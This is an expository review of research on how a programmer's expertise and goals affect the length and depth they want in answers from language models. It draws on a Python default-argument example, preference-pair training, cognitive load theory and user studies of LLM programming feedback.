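# How Expertise, First Language and Culture Affect the Length and Depth People Want in Technical Answers

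## Two correct answers to the same coding question

Many programmers now put their technical questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A technical question usually has more than one correct answer, and these answers can differ greatly in length and in how much they explain. Which one suits a reader depends partly on what they already know and partly on why they are asking. It may also depend on their first language and on habits of explanation they picked up at school or at work. This matters because developers train language models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. If the judges resemble one group of readers, the model may end up writing for that group.

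A programmer writes a Python function that adds a name to a list. If the caller doesn't pass a list, Python uses the function's *default argument*, which is an empty list. The programmer expects each of these calls to start with an empty list, and asks why names from earlier calls are still there.

```python
def add_name(name, names=[]):
    names.append(name)
    return names

print(add_name("Ana"))   # ['Ana']
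print(add_name("Ben"))   # ['Ana', 'Ben']
```

(The text after each `#` is a *comment*, a note for human readers that Python ignores. Here the comments show what the program prints.)

Answer A is a two-line fix:

> Replace the first line of the function with these two:
>
> ```python
> def add_name(name, names=None):
>     if names is None: names = []
> ```

Answer B goes through the fault step by step and puts comments in the code:

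> 1. Python runs the `def` line once, when it defines the function. At that moment it creates one empty list and keeps that list inside the function as the default for `names`.
> 2. The first call passes no list, so `names` refers to the list that Python kept. `append` changes that same list, which now holds `'Ana'`.
> 3. The second call passes no list either. It gets the same list, with `'Ana'` still in it, and adds `'Ben'`.
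> 4. The body of a function, unlike its `def` line, runs at every call. So make `None` the default and create the list in the body:
>
> ```python
> def add_name(name, names=None):   # None stands for "no list given"
>     if names is None:
>         names = []                # a new list for each such call
>     names.append(name)
>     return names
> ```

With either change, the second call prints `['Ben']`. *More Control Flow Tools* in the official Python tutorial recommends the same use of `None`, and *Compound statements* in the Python language reference confirms the mechanism in answer B.

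An experienced Python programmer who made this slip late in the day needs only answer A. Seeing `names=None` is enough to remind them of the problem, and in answer B they would skip four numbered steps to get to the code. A beginner can fix the fault by pasting in answer A, but will probably not learn why it works, and may later make the same mistake with a dictionary. Answer A doesn't explain when Python creates the list, or that `append` changes an existing list instead of making a new one. Someone fluent in another programming language may only need to learn when the list is created. Even answer B doesn't explain what a call is, or mention that if a caller does pass a list, the function will change that list. These are guesses based on the content of the two answers, not measurements of readers.

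### Length, verbosity and depth

*Length* is the number of words in an answer, or of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Answer A has about 20 words and answer B about 130, including code. *Verbosity* is length beyond what the question and its reader call for, so answer B may be verbose for the experienced programmer but not for the beginner. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a large public collection of judgments on pairs of answers, define verbosity relative to the length expected for the question, without considering who is reading. Two answers of equal length can therefore get different verbosity ratings.

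*Explanation depth* is how many reasoning steps and background concepts an answer spells out instead of assuming. A short answer can be deeper than a long one. Batchelder, in *Say it again*, explains the central point in one sentence by saying that a function stores a value for the default, not an expression. A 300-word answer would be shallower if it restated the question, listed other ways to type the fix and advised the asker to test the code, but never mentioned when Python creates the list. How much a compact explanation helps also depends on the reader. On a Python mailing list, someone who had found the tutorial's warning incomprehensible wanted to know how the list survives between calls. D'Aprano (2013), in *Default Value*, replied that Python keeps it inside the function object, in `__defaults__`. This is exact and brief, but a reader who has never heard of a function object would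 still need to find out what one is.

Code comments vary independently of these differences. Beside `names.append(name)`, the comment "add the name to the list" would repeat the code in English, adding length but no depth. The comment "a new list for each such call" gives a reason for the code. A writer could delete every comment from answer B and lose little, because the numbered steps contain the explanation, or could delete the steps and move their content into comments.

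Step-by-step order also doesn't guarantee depth. "Open the file, replace line 1, save, run it again" lists steps without explaining any of them, while the language reference explains the whole mechanism in one unnumbered paragraph. If an experiment found that beginners preferred B to A, it would not show which of these differences accounted for the preference.

### Skill, role and goal

*Skill* is how much a person knows about the subject, and *role* is their position, such as student or professional. Role is easier to ask about, but it is a poor stand-in for skill. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 243 programmers in the United States who solved coding tasks, most of them with help from a language model. Students made up 80% of the group, but only 35% of the group had less than two years of professional programming experience, so at least 45% were students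 with two or more years. Treating every student as a beginner would therefore have misclassified more than half of the students.

The opposite mistake is to forget that a professional can be a beginner. Segall (2016) complained on Python's public bug tracker about the tutorial's warning on default arguments. Segall knew many programming languages and had taught programming language theory, but was new to Python and found the short warning confusing. Segall proposed a replacement of several hundred words, with a worked series of calls, explaining that shorter drafts had glossed over important details. Raymond Hettinger, a core developer of Python, rejected it because a tutorial should introduce the language quickly. Hettinger also tried the existing warning on a Python class. The learners found it clear enough, and all of them understood that Python evaluates the default once and what to do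 about it.

This episode does not settle which text is better, because Hettinger gave no figures, did not try the long version on the class, and did not say how much the learners already knew. Still, it shows that knowledgeable people do not always want the short text. Because Segall knew C++ and Java, he had questions about where the value is stored and for how long, which a newcomer to programming might not think to ask. He also wanted to predict the function's behavior under a range of conditions, while the class needed to avoid the trap.

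Which answer people want depends on their goal, whatever their skill or role, so the same person may want answer A one day and answer B another. A student with an assignment due at midnight may want only answer A. A professional who must find every such fault in a colleague's code needs to understand the mechanism, because the fix for one function doesn't show where to look for the other faults.

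### How a choice between two answers trains a model

A *preference pair* consists of a question, two answers to it, and a record of which answer somebody judged better. The judge, called a *labeler*, is often a paid worker and sometimes a language model. Wang and colleagues collected over 40,000 such pairs. Three to five labelers compared the answers in each pair, decided whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and gave a brief reason. For code, they also had to consider whether the answer contained enough comments, which is a different amount for a beginner than for an expert.

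Developers use these pairs to train a *reward model*, which can score any answer, to give the answer that labelers preferred the higher score in as many pairs as possible. They then use the reward model to train the language model itself. The language model writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

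Suppose the labelers pick answer B. A reward model trained only on their choices can't separate the effects of B's explanation, comments, numbered steps and length, so it may learn to score any of these highly. Unless the asker mentioned being a beginner or an expert, the comparison also contains nothing that links the choice to one kind of reader. Any resulting preference can shape the *default answer*, which a model gives when the user hasn't mentioned their background or the length they want.

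Rewarding correctness alone would not solve the problem. Developers already do something close to this in some fields where a program can check the result; Wang and colleagues mention mathematics, logical reasoning and competitive programming. But in the example, both answers would pass a check that called the function twice and looked at what came back. Correctness also does not guarantee that a reader can use an answer. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave people step-by-step plans, written by language models, for solving math and trivia questions. They then examined 100 failed attempts, by people and by a software agent, on the least helpful plans. Most of the failures came at correct steps that the person or agent carried out badly.

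### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers often get conflicting results about which answer suits which reader, depending on whether they ask people what they want, watch what they choose, have them rate the answer they got, or measure what they can do with it.

*Stated preference* is what people say they want in a survey, an interview or a settings page. It can reveal wishes that no available answer satisfies. For example, some participants in the study by Mozannar and colleagues wanted the chat assistant to give only code unless the user asked for an explanation. But stated preferences cannot show whether the same people would prefer the shorter answer once they saw it. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people said they valued with how they rated answers. The 1,396 people in their data first stated how much seven qualities, such as factuality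 and helpfulness, mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 answers. The survey had not asked about length, but of the twelve textual features measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale.

People's priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave to length, but participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. A stated preference seems to be more predictive when it names the specific quality being predicted. These were general conversations from 2023 with a median answer of 57 words, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone wants a programming answer of 800 words instead of 400.

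A preference pair records which of two answers a person chose. Unlike a survey, it makes people compare answers, and they don't have to agree on what a score of 70 means. It doesn't record why they chose an answer or whether they were right. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh et al., 2023) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and classified 77% of all the answers as verbose. Participants in its user study still preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time because they were comprehensive and articulate, and overlooked the misinformation in them 39% of the time. Models have become far more accurate since 2023, but the appeal of a full, well-written answer may not have faded.

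Balepur and colleagues tested more directly whether people choose the answer that helps them more. Their 126 participants looked at two plans for a question, picked the one they expected to help more, and then worked with one of the two, assigned at random. The plan that most people picked was the more helpful one for 52% of the math questions and about 56% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. Individuals did about equally well with the plan they had picked and the one they had rejected, so personal taste does not explain the gap between preference and helpfulness. People tended to pick plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. Shorter plans did help with trivia, but brevity made no detectable difference in math. These participants leaned toward brevity, while the raters in Chen and colleagues' data leaned toward length, perhaps because people who are about to carry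 out the steps see length as work.

A *satisfaction rating* is the score a person gives an answer, or a whole session, after reading or using it. It records the person's experience, which developers have good reason to care about, but it also reflects things other than the text, such as how quickly the answer arrived. When Mozannar and colleagues asked participants to rate their assistant's helpfulness out of 10, CodeLlama-34b got 3.3 and the smaller CodeLlama-7b got 4.19. In the chat version, however, people using the larger model finished tasks 22.8% faster on average than those using the smaller one. Participants complained that the larger model's code suggestions ignored the context and that its chat replies were slow to arrive. Ratings of learning need the same caution, because only a test could show whether people learned. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a paper on how AI agents remember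 users' preferences, cites a laptop-advice chatbot whose novice users felt they learned more when each technical term came with a one-sentence explanation.

*Performance on a task*, meaning whether people reach the right result and how fast, comes closest to showing what helps. It needs more care than the other measures because results also depend on skill, so a skilled person may succeed despite a bad answer and an unskilled one may fail despite a good answer. Balepur and colleagues dealt with this by using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's skill and each item's difficulty together. Performance doesn't show whether people will accept the answer that helps them, and it depends on the researcher's choice of task. Even two measures from the same session can disagree. With GPT-3.5, Mozannar and colleagues' participants took 78 seconds less per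 task than the 400 seconds people needed without a model, but no model produced a statistically detectable increase in the number of tasks people completed in 35 minutes. For the function that remembers names, a researcher could time how long people take to remove the fault, or check a month later whether they spot the same fault in a dictionary. Answer A would probably do well on the first test and answer B on the second.

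## How prior knowledge changes which explanation helps

Whether answer B would help someone spot the same fault in a dictionary a month later depends on what that person already knows. Educational psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, mostly with lessons on subjects such as electrical circuits, and have repeatedly found that explanations that help beginners can hold back people who know the subject. They usually explain this with *cognitive load theory*, which starts from the limits of human memory.

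### Why the same text is more work for some readers

*Working memory* holds what a person is consciously thinking about. It can hold only a few unfamiliar items, and only briefly. Long-term memory has no comparable limit, and people organize much of what they keep there into *schemas*, structures that let them treat many details as a single item (Kalyuga, 2007, *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*).

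To see why the second call to the function that stores names prints two names, a beginner has to keep the first three steps of answer B in mind together. An experienced Python programmer recognizes `names=[]` as a familiar trap and recalls the whole explanation, along with the fix, as one item.

People also use schemas to decide what to do next. Someone without a suitable schema has to search for a solution. A beginner might rename the list, then empty it after printing, then move the `print` calls, running the program each time. Even if the search succeeds, it uses up the working memory the beginner needs to notice why it worked. A *worked example* shows a problem with every step of its solution, much as Answer B does. This spares beginners the search and lets them attend to how the steps connect. They therefore tend to learn more by studying worked examples than by solving similar problems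 unaided, which researchers call the *worked-example effect*.

*Intrinsic load* is the mental work of making the connections needed to understand something. *Extraneous load* is mental work that doesn't add to understanding, often caused by how the material is presented. For a beginner, working out how running the `def` line only once leads to a shared list is intrinsic load, while looking back and forth between step 3 and the code to find the line it refers to is extraneous load. Both use the same working memory, so a badly arranged explanation can leave too little room for the idea it explains.

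The same sentence can impose intrinsic load on one reader and extraneous load on another. An experienced programmer already knows what step 1 of answer B explains, but has to read it to find that out and then match its wording to their own understanding. According to Kalyuga, unneeded guidance adds load because of this matching. The result is the *expertise reversal effect*, in which guidance that helps beginners can stop helping, or do harm, as their knowledge grows.

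"Expertise" here means only fluency in one class of tasks, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. By this standard, Segall, who had taught programming language theory, was a beginner in Python's default arguments but had plenty of related knowledge to connect them to.

### Turning beginners into experts

Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller tested the theory in experiments published from 1998 to 2001. They trained the same people intensively in a narrow task over a few weeks and compared two kinds of instruction at several stages.

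In the 1998 experiment, some trainees studied electrical wiring diagrams with written explanations embedded in them, while others studied the diagrams alone. Among beginners, those with explanations scored 1.89 standard deviations higher on a test of finding faults. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 large.) After the training, the group with only the diagrams scored 0.88 standard deviations higher. The experienced trainees also rated the diagrams without explanations as easier to process. The figure for beginners comes from 17 people, so its exact size is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large change.

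In the experiment closest to programming, the advantage of worked examples shrank with training but did not reverse. Trainees learned to write programs for relay circuits, which use electrically operated switches, either by studying worked examples or by solving problems. Beginners who studied worked examples were 0.90 standard deviations ahead of those who solved problems, and 0.23 ahead after training. A companion experiment, on writing equations for such circuits, began with trainees who already knew something about them. Those who solved problems led by 0.26 at the start, which Kalyuga treats as no difference, and by 0.75 after training.

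These lessons used diagrams and exercises, whereas a chatbot's answer is mostly prose and code. McNamara and colleagues (1996) tested prose by having people read a science text either in a sparse version or in one with added explanations that connected its ideas. Readers who knew little about the subject did better with the fuller version. Knowledgeable readers did better with the sparse one on questions that required inference or problem solving, but the fuller version helped both groups on questions that only required reproducing what the text contained.

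McNamara and colleagues thought knowledgeable readers benefited from the sparse text because filling its gaps made them think harder, not because it spared them wasted effort. If unneeded sentences only waste effort, a short technical answer should help an experienced programmer in any situation. But if the benefit comes from filling gaps, a short answer teaches that programmer something only if they stop to fill them, which someone in a hurry may not do.

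Small choices in an explanation can have opposite effects on different readers. Yeung and colleagues (1998) put definitions of unfamiliar words either directly above them or in a glossary at the end. Schoolchildren understood the text better with the definitions above the words, while university students did better with the glossary, which they could ignore. A programming answer that defines every term as it comes up resembles the version that helped the children.

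### The pooled evidence

Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025) combined the results of many such experiments in a meta-analysis. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Learning and the Brain's summary for teachers, the meta-analysis covered 60 studies with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with high support than with low support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while learners with a lot of prior knowledge did better with low support, by 0.428. If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner given high support would outscore about 69% of beginners given low support, and the average knowledgeable learner given low support would outscore about 67% of knowledgeable learners given high support.

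The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear for adults learning a technical subject. But these averages cover many kinds of support, including narration, hints and the order of exercises, so they do not measure the effect of making a written answer 200 words longer.

There are exceptions. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* describes earlier findings as contradictory and cites an experiment on mathematical argumentation in which worked examples were particularly effective for students with more prior knowledge, perhaps because those students could better tell what was relevant. The effect can also depend on how difficult the material is. Kalyuga reviews a study of chemistry students using a gas simulation, in which added pictures hindered knowledgeable students when the material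 involved two variables at a time but helped everyone when it involved three. An experienced programmer facing a very complex bug may likewise want every step spelled out.

### Testing the idea on programming help

Two studies from 2026 looked for similar effects in explanations written by language models. Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, worked with an online course in web development. When a student's code failed, the student saw the usual error messages and, in about three-fifths of cases, feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well. The feedback came in three formats:

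- *General feedback* listed up to three problems, each with a fix and a reason.
- *Single-issue feedback* gave one problem with its fix and reason, so as not to overwhelm beginners.
- *Diagnostic feedback* listed up to three problems, with their location and impact, but no fixes. The researchers based it on the expertise reversal effect and had advanced students in mind.

Each student received a randomly chosen format for each assignment, rather than one matched to the student. This made it possible to check whether beginners and advanced students benefited from different formats.

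Compared with error messages alone, students' estimated time to a correct solution fell by about 19% with single-issue feedback and 18% with diagnostic feedback, but only 11% with general feedback, which gave the most guidance.

The researchers counted 111 students with less than three years of programming experience as novices and 38 with more as advanced. The effect of each format on solution time did not differ detectably between the two groups. However, single-issue feedback, though meant for beginners, reduced the number of attempts by about 20% among advanced students and by less than 5% among novices. Perhaps advanced students could find the remaining problems themselves once they had fixed the one in the feedback.

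This is weak evidence against the expertise reversal effect. Years of experience are a rough measure of skill, the advanced group was small, and the prompts for all three formats asked for concise feedback, so nobody received a long explanation. The outcome measured was speed, which may not reflect what students learned. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose an answer's format by years of experience alone. Mihaylova and colleagues found that differences between students outweighed the effects of experience.

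Detail also has a drawback that cognitive load theory doesn't cover. In the part of the course about technologies newer than the model's training data, diagnostic feedback worked best, probably because the model could recognize a fault but suggested fixes for older versions. Today's models know about more recent software, but any model can make this mistake with a library released after its training, and a more detailed answer gives it more chances to.

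Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, kept the number of explanations the same and changed what they covered. The 971 participants were first-year engineering students learning to program in C. Each student saw two short programs that used recursion (a function calling itself) and read three short explanations of each. In the generic condition, GPT-4o had answered the same request three times, so the explanations largely repeated one another. In the diverse condition, one explanation covered what the code did, another the concept behind it, and another the program's goal.

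On multiple-choice questions, at least 87% of students answered correctly in every condition, which left little room for improvement. On questions that required a written answer, students with diverse explanations scored 7.7 to 8.1 percentage points higher for all three programs in the study. But the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.095), so it could reflect a small benefit or none. The type of question affected scores more than the type of explanation did. For a program that added up a list of numbers, nearly 90% of students picked the right multiple-choice answer about recursion, but fewer than half could correctly compare recursion with a loop in their own words.

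Bernstein and colleagues did not measure what students knew about recursion beforehand, so their trial cannot show an expertise reversal. If diverse explanations helped beginners and slightly hindered others, the average result would not show it. In each group, between 16% and 22% of students commented, for example, that they had not needed or read the explanations, or that the code was too easy. Some of these students may have needed only one of the three explanations, or none.

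### When the goal is to finish

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment for Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, to test whether programmers learn from an unfamiliar task when they use AI to finish it. The 52 participants used Python at least once a week, and most were professional or freelance programmers. More than half had coded for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

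Shen and Tamkin gave the participants up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and told them to work as fast as they could. Everyone could search the web, and half could also ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

InfoQ (2026) reports average quiz scores of 50% for the group with the assistant and 67% for the group without it. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations, and it was largest on debugging questions. People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. They also ran into fewer errors, with a median of one compared with three, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that the group without the assistant learned from working through its errors.

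This comparison groups together everyone who had an assistant, whatever they asked it for. How they used it is more informative about the value of explanation. Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the assistant group into six patterns of use, based on screen recordings.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
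| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The people who had the assistant write everything and those who asked questions afterwards both got working code. Those who asked questions worked a few minutes longer and scored much higher on the quiz. One group had four people and the other had two, so this is only weak evidence. The participants also chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

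For someone who will never use Trio again, 19.5 minutes and a low quiz score may be the best result in the table. Someone who has to maintain the code for the next two years would probably benefit from taking the extra minutes. Both people know the same amount about Trio, and they might ask the assistant the same first question.

Two other studies from 2026 also link reliance on AI with weaker skills. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people worked alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had requested help did worse in the last phase. *When the Scaffold Stays On* followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users linked to the rosters of two elite student competitions. These strong programmers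 may use AI differently, or the competitions may select people who keep practicing on their own. In both studies, people who were already struggling may have been more likely to turn to AI.

### From what teaches to what people want

Most of these experiments measured learning or speed rather than preference, so they don't show that beginners want long answers and experts want short ones. The closest measure of preference in the circuit experiments is the difficulty rating. Experienced trainees found the bare diagram easier and also learned more from it. If people like what is easy to process, experienced programmers should like short answers.

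What feels easy to people who are still learning may not help them. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants with the assistant rated the Trio tasks as easier than those without it did, but scored lower on the quiz. They were partly aware of this, since they also reported having learned less. Students in Bernstein and colleagues' trial rated their explanations as similarly helpful whichever kind they received, and Balepur and colleagues found that people are poor at picking the plan that will help them. These findings make it risky to infer a beginner's preference from a beginner's test score.

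Preferences may also change within an hour. After the quiz, some of Shen and Tamkin's participants wished they had read the generated code more carefully or asked for deeper explanations, and said they had been "lazy." A survey at that point would have found a demand for depth. Behavior during the tasks was more varied. Of the 25 people whose sessions Shen and Tamkin could analyze, 21 asked for at least one explanation despite being told to hurry, and the other four asked only for code. Requests for explanations outnumbered requests for code by 79 to 51.

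Laboratory lessons also differ from help in the middle of a task. Trainees studying a diagram with embedded text can hardly avoid reading the text, and Kalyuga expects unneeded guidance to do the most harm in that situation. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can skip to the code, so an overlong answer should do less harm to an experienced programmer, provided the fix is easy to find. But a programmer in the middle of a task is already keeping track of their own program, which leaves less working memory for even a useful explanation.

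A beginner who gets too short an answer can ask a follow-up question, unlike the reader of a printed lesson, but only if they know what to ask. Someone who pastes in answer A and sees `['Ben']` has no obvious reason to ask when Python creates a default list.

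## What beginners and experienced programmers prefer

In studies that compare beginners with experienced programmers, both groups tend to like compact explanations that make the cause of a problem clear. These studies offer little evidence that beginners want long explanations and experienced programmers want short ones. In one set of records, the most expert developers were less likely than others to want a brief answer.

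### Three messages for the same fault

When a Python program fails, Python prints an error message that names the type of error and points to a line of code. Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026), in *Beyond the Traceback*, tested whether a language model could write more useful messages, and whether the best version depended on the reader's skill. They recruited 103 people with some Python experience through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person tried to repair one short program with a single fault, using one of three messages:

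- The *standard* message came from Python itself.
- The *concise* message named the error and the line, stated the cause and hinted at a fix, in about 20 to 25 words.
- The *scaffolded* message took three to five encouraging sentences, which also suggested what the programmer had probably meant to do.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by today's standards, wrote the concise and scaffolded messages.

The researchers measured skill with eight multiple-choice questions about reading and debugging Python. People with at least six correct answers were classed as higher-skill and those with three or fewer as lower-skill. Those in between counted as higher-skill if they had at least five years of Python experience. In a pilot of the questions with 60 people, scores barely correlated with years of general programming experience (0.06) and correlated weakly with years of Python experience (0.28). Mihaylova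 and colleagues used years of experience to separate novices from advanced students, so their groups may have overlapped a good deal in skill.

Participants had three attempts at the repair. The table gives the share who succeeded.

| Group | Standard message | Concise message | Scaffolded message |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lower skill (38 people) | 46% | 54% | 42% |
| Higher skill (65 people) | 68% | 82% | 90% |

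The scaffolded message had the lowest success rate in the lower-skill group and the highest in the higher-skill group, the opposite of what the expertise reversal effect predicts. But the differences between messages were not statistically significant, and in the lower-skill group they amounted to one or two people. Six of 13 succeeded with the standard message, seven of 13 with the concise one and five of 12 with the scaffolded one. If the true success rates were 42% with the scaffolded message and 54% with the concise one, a study would need about 270 lower-skill people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

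One of the four programs also accounts for much of the apparent benefit in the higher-skill group. It contained an unclosed string that began on line 17, but Python's standard message pointed to line 36. The rewritten messages gave the correct line. Among higher-skill participants with this program, two of six succeeded with the standard message, five of six with the concise one and four of five with the scaffolded one. On the other three programs together, the group's success rates were 81%, 81% and 94%, in the same order. The correct line number may have helped these participants more than the extra text did.

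After the repair, participants rated the message they had seen. Lower-skill participants who saw the concise message agreed less strongly that the wording wasted mental effort than those who saw Python's standard message (p = 0.039). The scaffolded message had a similar advantage that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Higher-skill participants found the concise message easier to understand than the standard one (p = 0.005) and more helpful for recognizing the underlying error (p = 0.004).

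Higher-skill participants also found the scaffolded message wordier than the standard one (p = 0.035). Moraru and colleagues report no such difference for the lower-skill group, but this doesn't establish that only experienced programmers mind extra words. The lower-skill group was smaller, so the same difference could have gone undetected there, and the researchers compared messages within each group, not the two groups with each other. The higher-skill group also had its highest success rate with the scaffolded message. If that result isn't due to chance, a message can be longer than people like and still help them.

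Each participant saw only one message, so nobody chose between a short and a long one. The two rewritten messages differed in tone and content as well as length. Across all participants, ratings of these two differed significantly only on vocabulary, which people found simpler in the concise message.

### Experts choosing feedback meant for beginners

Side-by-side choices show a similarly small gap between beginners and experts. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correct Patches*, trained a language model to explain faults in code, and wrote separate criteria for the feedback that novices and experienced developers need. The criteria cover seven qualities, including these four:

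| Quality | For novices | For experienced developers |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | Simple words and short sentences, without jargon | As little prose as possible, leaving out obvious context |
| Explainability | A plain reason for each change | A short rationale with the main trade-offs |
| Completeness | The fix, basic checks and common beginner mistakes | Edge cases, compatibility and ways the code could fail |
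| Actionability | Code to paste in and a quick test | Steps that use the team's testing tools, and a way to undo the change |

Brevity is a criterion in both columns. The columns differ mainly in what the feedback should cover, and an answer that met all the criteria for experienced developers could easily be longer than one for novices. Fang and colleagues took the seven qualities from research on code review and adapted them for each group using their own judgment, so the criteria are informed guesses about what each group needs rather than a record of what its members asked for.

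The training method, *DPO-F+*, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO does not need a separate reward model, but DPO-F+ adds scores from one because a preference pair alone does not show how much better the preferred answer is.

Automated tests and GPT-4's scores, rather than people, determined which answers counted as preferred for training. The researchers started with programs that 53 novices had written for three introductory C++ problems. They made further versions automatically, for example by renaming variables, which gave them 534 different programs. Three language models then wrote feedback and a corrected version for each program, and GPT-4 scored the feedback from 1 to 5 on each of the seven qualities. Feedback counted as preferred if its corrected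 program passed every test and its average score was at least 4, and as rejected otherwise. This produced 6,284 pairs, in which correctness and style are hard to separate because feedback could be rejected for failing on either.

For the human study, Fang and colleagues recruited 200 developers who knew some C++. Each developer looked at 20 faulty programs and, for each one, chose among feedback from the original model, a version trained with ordinary DPO and a version trained with DPO-F+. The DPO-F+ feedback was mainly for novices. Developers chose it 54.3% of the time, ordinary DPO feedback 23.1% and the original model's feedback 22.6%.

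| Self-described level | People | Preferred the DPO-F+ feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Beginner | 90 | 71.5% of comparisons |
| Intermediate | 64 | 61.6% |
| Advanced | 29 | 64.3% |
| Expert | 17 | 73.0% |

These rates must measure something other than the share of three-way choices, because the overall share, 54.3%, could not be lower than every group's share. They may come from comparing DPO-F+ with one other version at a time. Experts chose the beginner-oriented feedback about as often as beginners did, and the people in between chose it somewhat less. With only 17 experts, a few people with strong preferences could have moved the experts' rate by several points.

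Experts may have picked the preferred feedback because it was more often correct, so this result doesn't show that they like long explanations. It also doesn't show that the preferred feedback was longer. Two reviewers read samples of the feedback without the corrected code and found that it identified the cause and proposed a valid fix in 50% of samples from the original model, 57% from ordinary DPO and 66% from DPO-F+.

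The feedback also differed in structure. In an example from the paper, the original model's feedback repeats itself and mixes symptoms with fixes, while the DPO-F+ feedback gives a short series of steps with a reason for each change. GPT-4 rated the DPO-F+ feedback higher on all seven qualities, including conciseness (3.95 compared with 3.09). Experts may have liked it partly because it was more concise.

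Experts also had no chance to choose feedback written for experts. Fang and colleagues trained a model on faults from real software projects, using the criteria for experienced developers, but they evaluated it only automatically because they thought the tasks were too complex for recruited participants to judge. Their human study therefore suggests only that experts don't reject plainly written feedback when the alternatives are less accurate and less organized.

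### Answers above and below the user's level

*Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 25,033 English-language conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from June 2024. Users asked their own questions and got answers at many different levels. About a quarter of the conversations (6,078) were about programming, and the rest covered subjects such as writing, finance and biology.

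GPT-4-Turbo rated each user's expertise on a five-level scale from novice to expert, based on the user's side of the conversation. It rated the chatbot's answers on the same scale, based on the chatbot's side. Another automated method estimated user satisfaction from −100 to 100. By GPT-4-Turbo's ratings, 64% of users were novices, while 77% of conversations had answers at the top two levels, proficient and expert.

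Users were less satisfied with answers below their level. Satisfaction was negative, on average, once the gap reached one level, and was lower for larger gaps. Answers above the user's level did not reduce satisfaction as much. Users at every level tended to be more satisfied with proficient or expert answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that beginners need simple ones.

For simple tasks, such as recalling or understanding a fact, satisfaction had almost no correlation (−0.04) with the gap between the user's level and the answer's. For tasks that involved applying, analyzing, evaluating or creating something, the correlation was −0.29, so users tended to be less satisfied the further their level exceeded the answer's. For example, an experienced programmer may not mind a basic answer to a question about syntax but may find one useless when deciding how to restructure a program.

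Palta and colleagues also measured engagement by counting the words each user wrote. Users at each level tended to write more when the chatbot answered at about their own level. This suggests that matching has some effect, but it's hard to say whether writing more is good. Users may write a lot out of interest or to clear up repeated misunderstandings. A novice who gets a complete answer from an expert-level chatbot may write less because they have nothing left to ask.

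The level of an answer is also different from its length. The instructions given to GPT-4-Turbo described an expert as someone with a deep understanding of the subject who uses specialized terms, accurate facts and good sources. A one-sentence answer could fit that description, so the study can't show whether experienced users wanted more text or only more advanced text.

The model's expertise labels are uncertain too. Three of the researchers checked 150 conversations by hand and agreed with the model at least 70% of the time. They used three levels of expertise because they found five too hard to tell apart. The model may also mistake an experienced programmer for a novice if they type a short, careless question, because it shows little of what they know.

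The results are also correlations. The difference in level accounted for about 11% of the variation in satisfaction, and some of that may reflect the quality of the answers, since a vague or mistaken answer would both look less expert and disappoint the user. The model labeled the chatbot's side as novice in 17% of conversations, and some of these may have been failed answers or refusals rather than attempts at simplicity.

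### What students want from an explanation

Students often read explanations to learn, so they might want more detail than a professional who knows equally little about the subject. In *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models*, Leinonen, Sarsa and colleagues (2023) asked 954 students in a first-year C programming course to rate explanations of three short functions. Students in the course had written half of the explanations, and GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT, had written the other half.

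Students rated GPT-3's explanations as easier to understand than student-written ones (4.12 vs. 3.75 on a five-point scale) and more accurate (4.00 vs. 3.78). Length doesn't account for this, since the two sets did not differ significantly in actual length or in how students judged their length.

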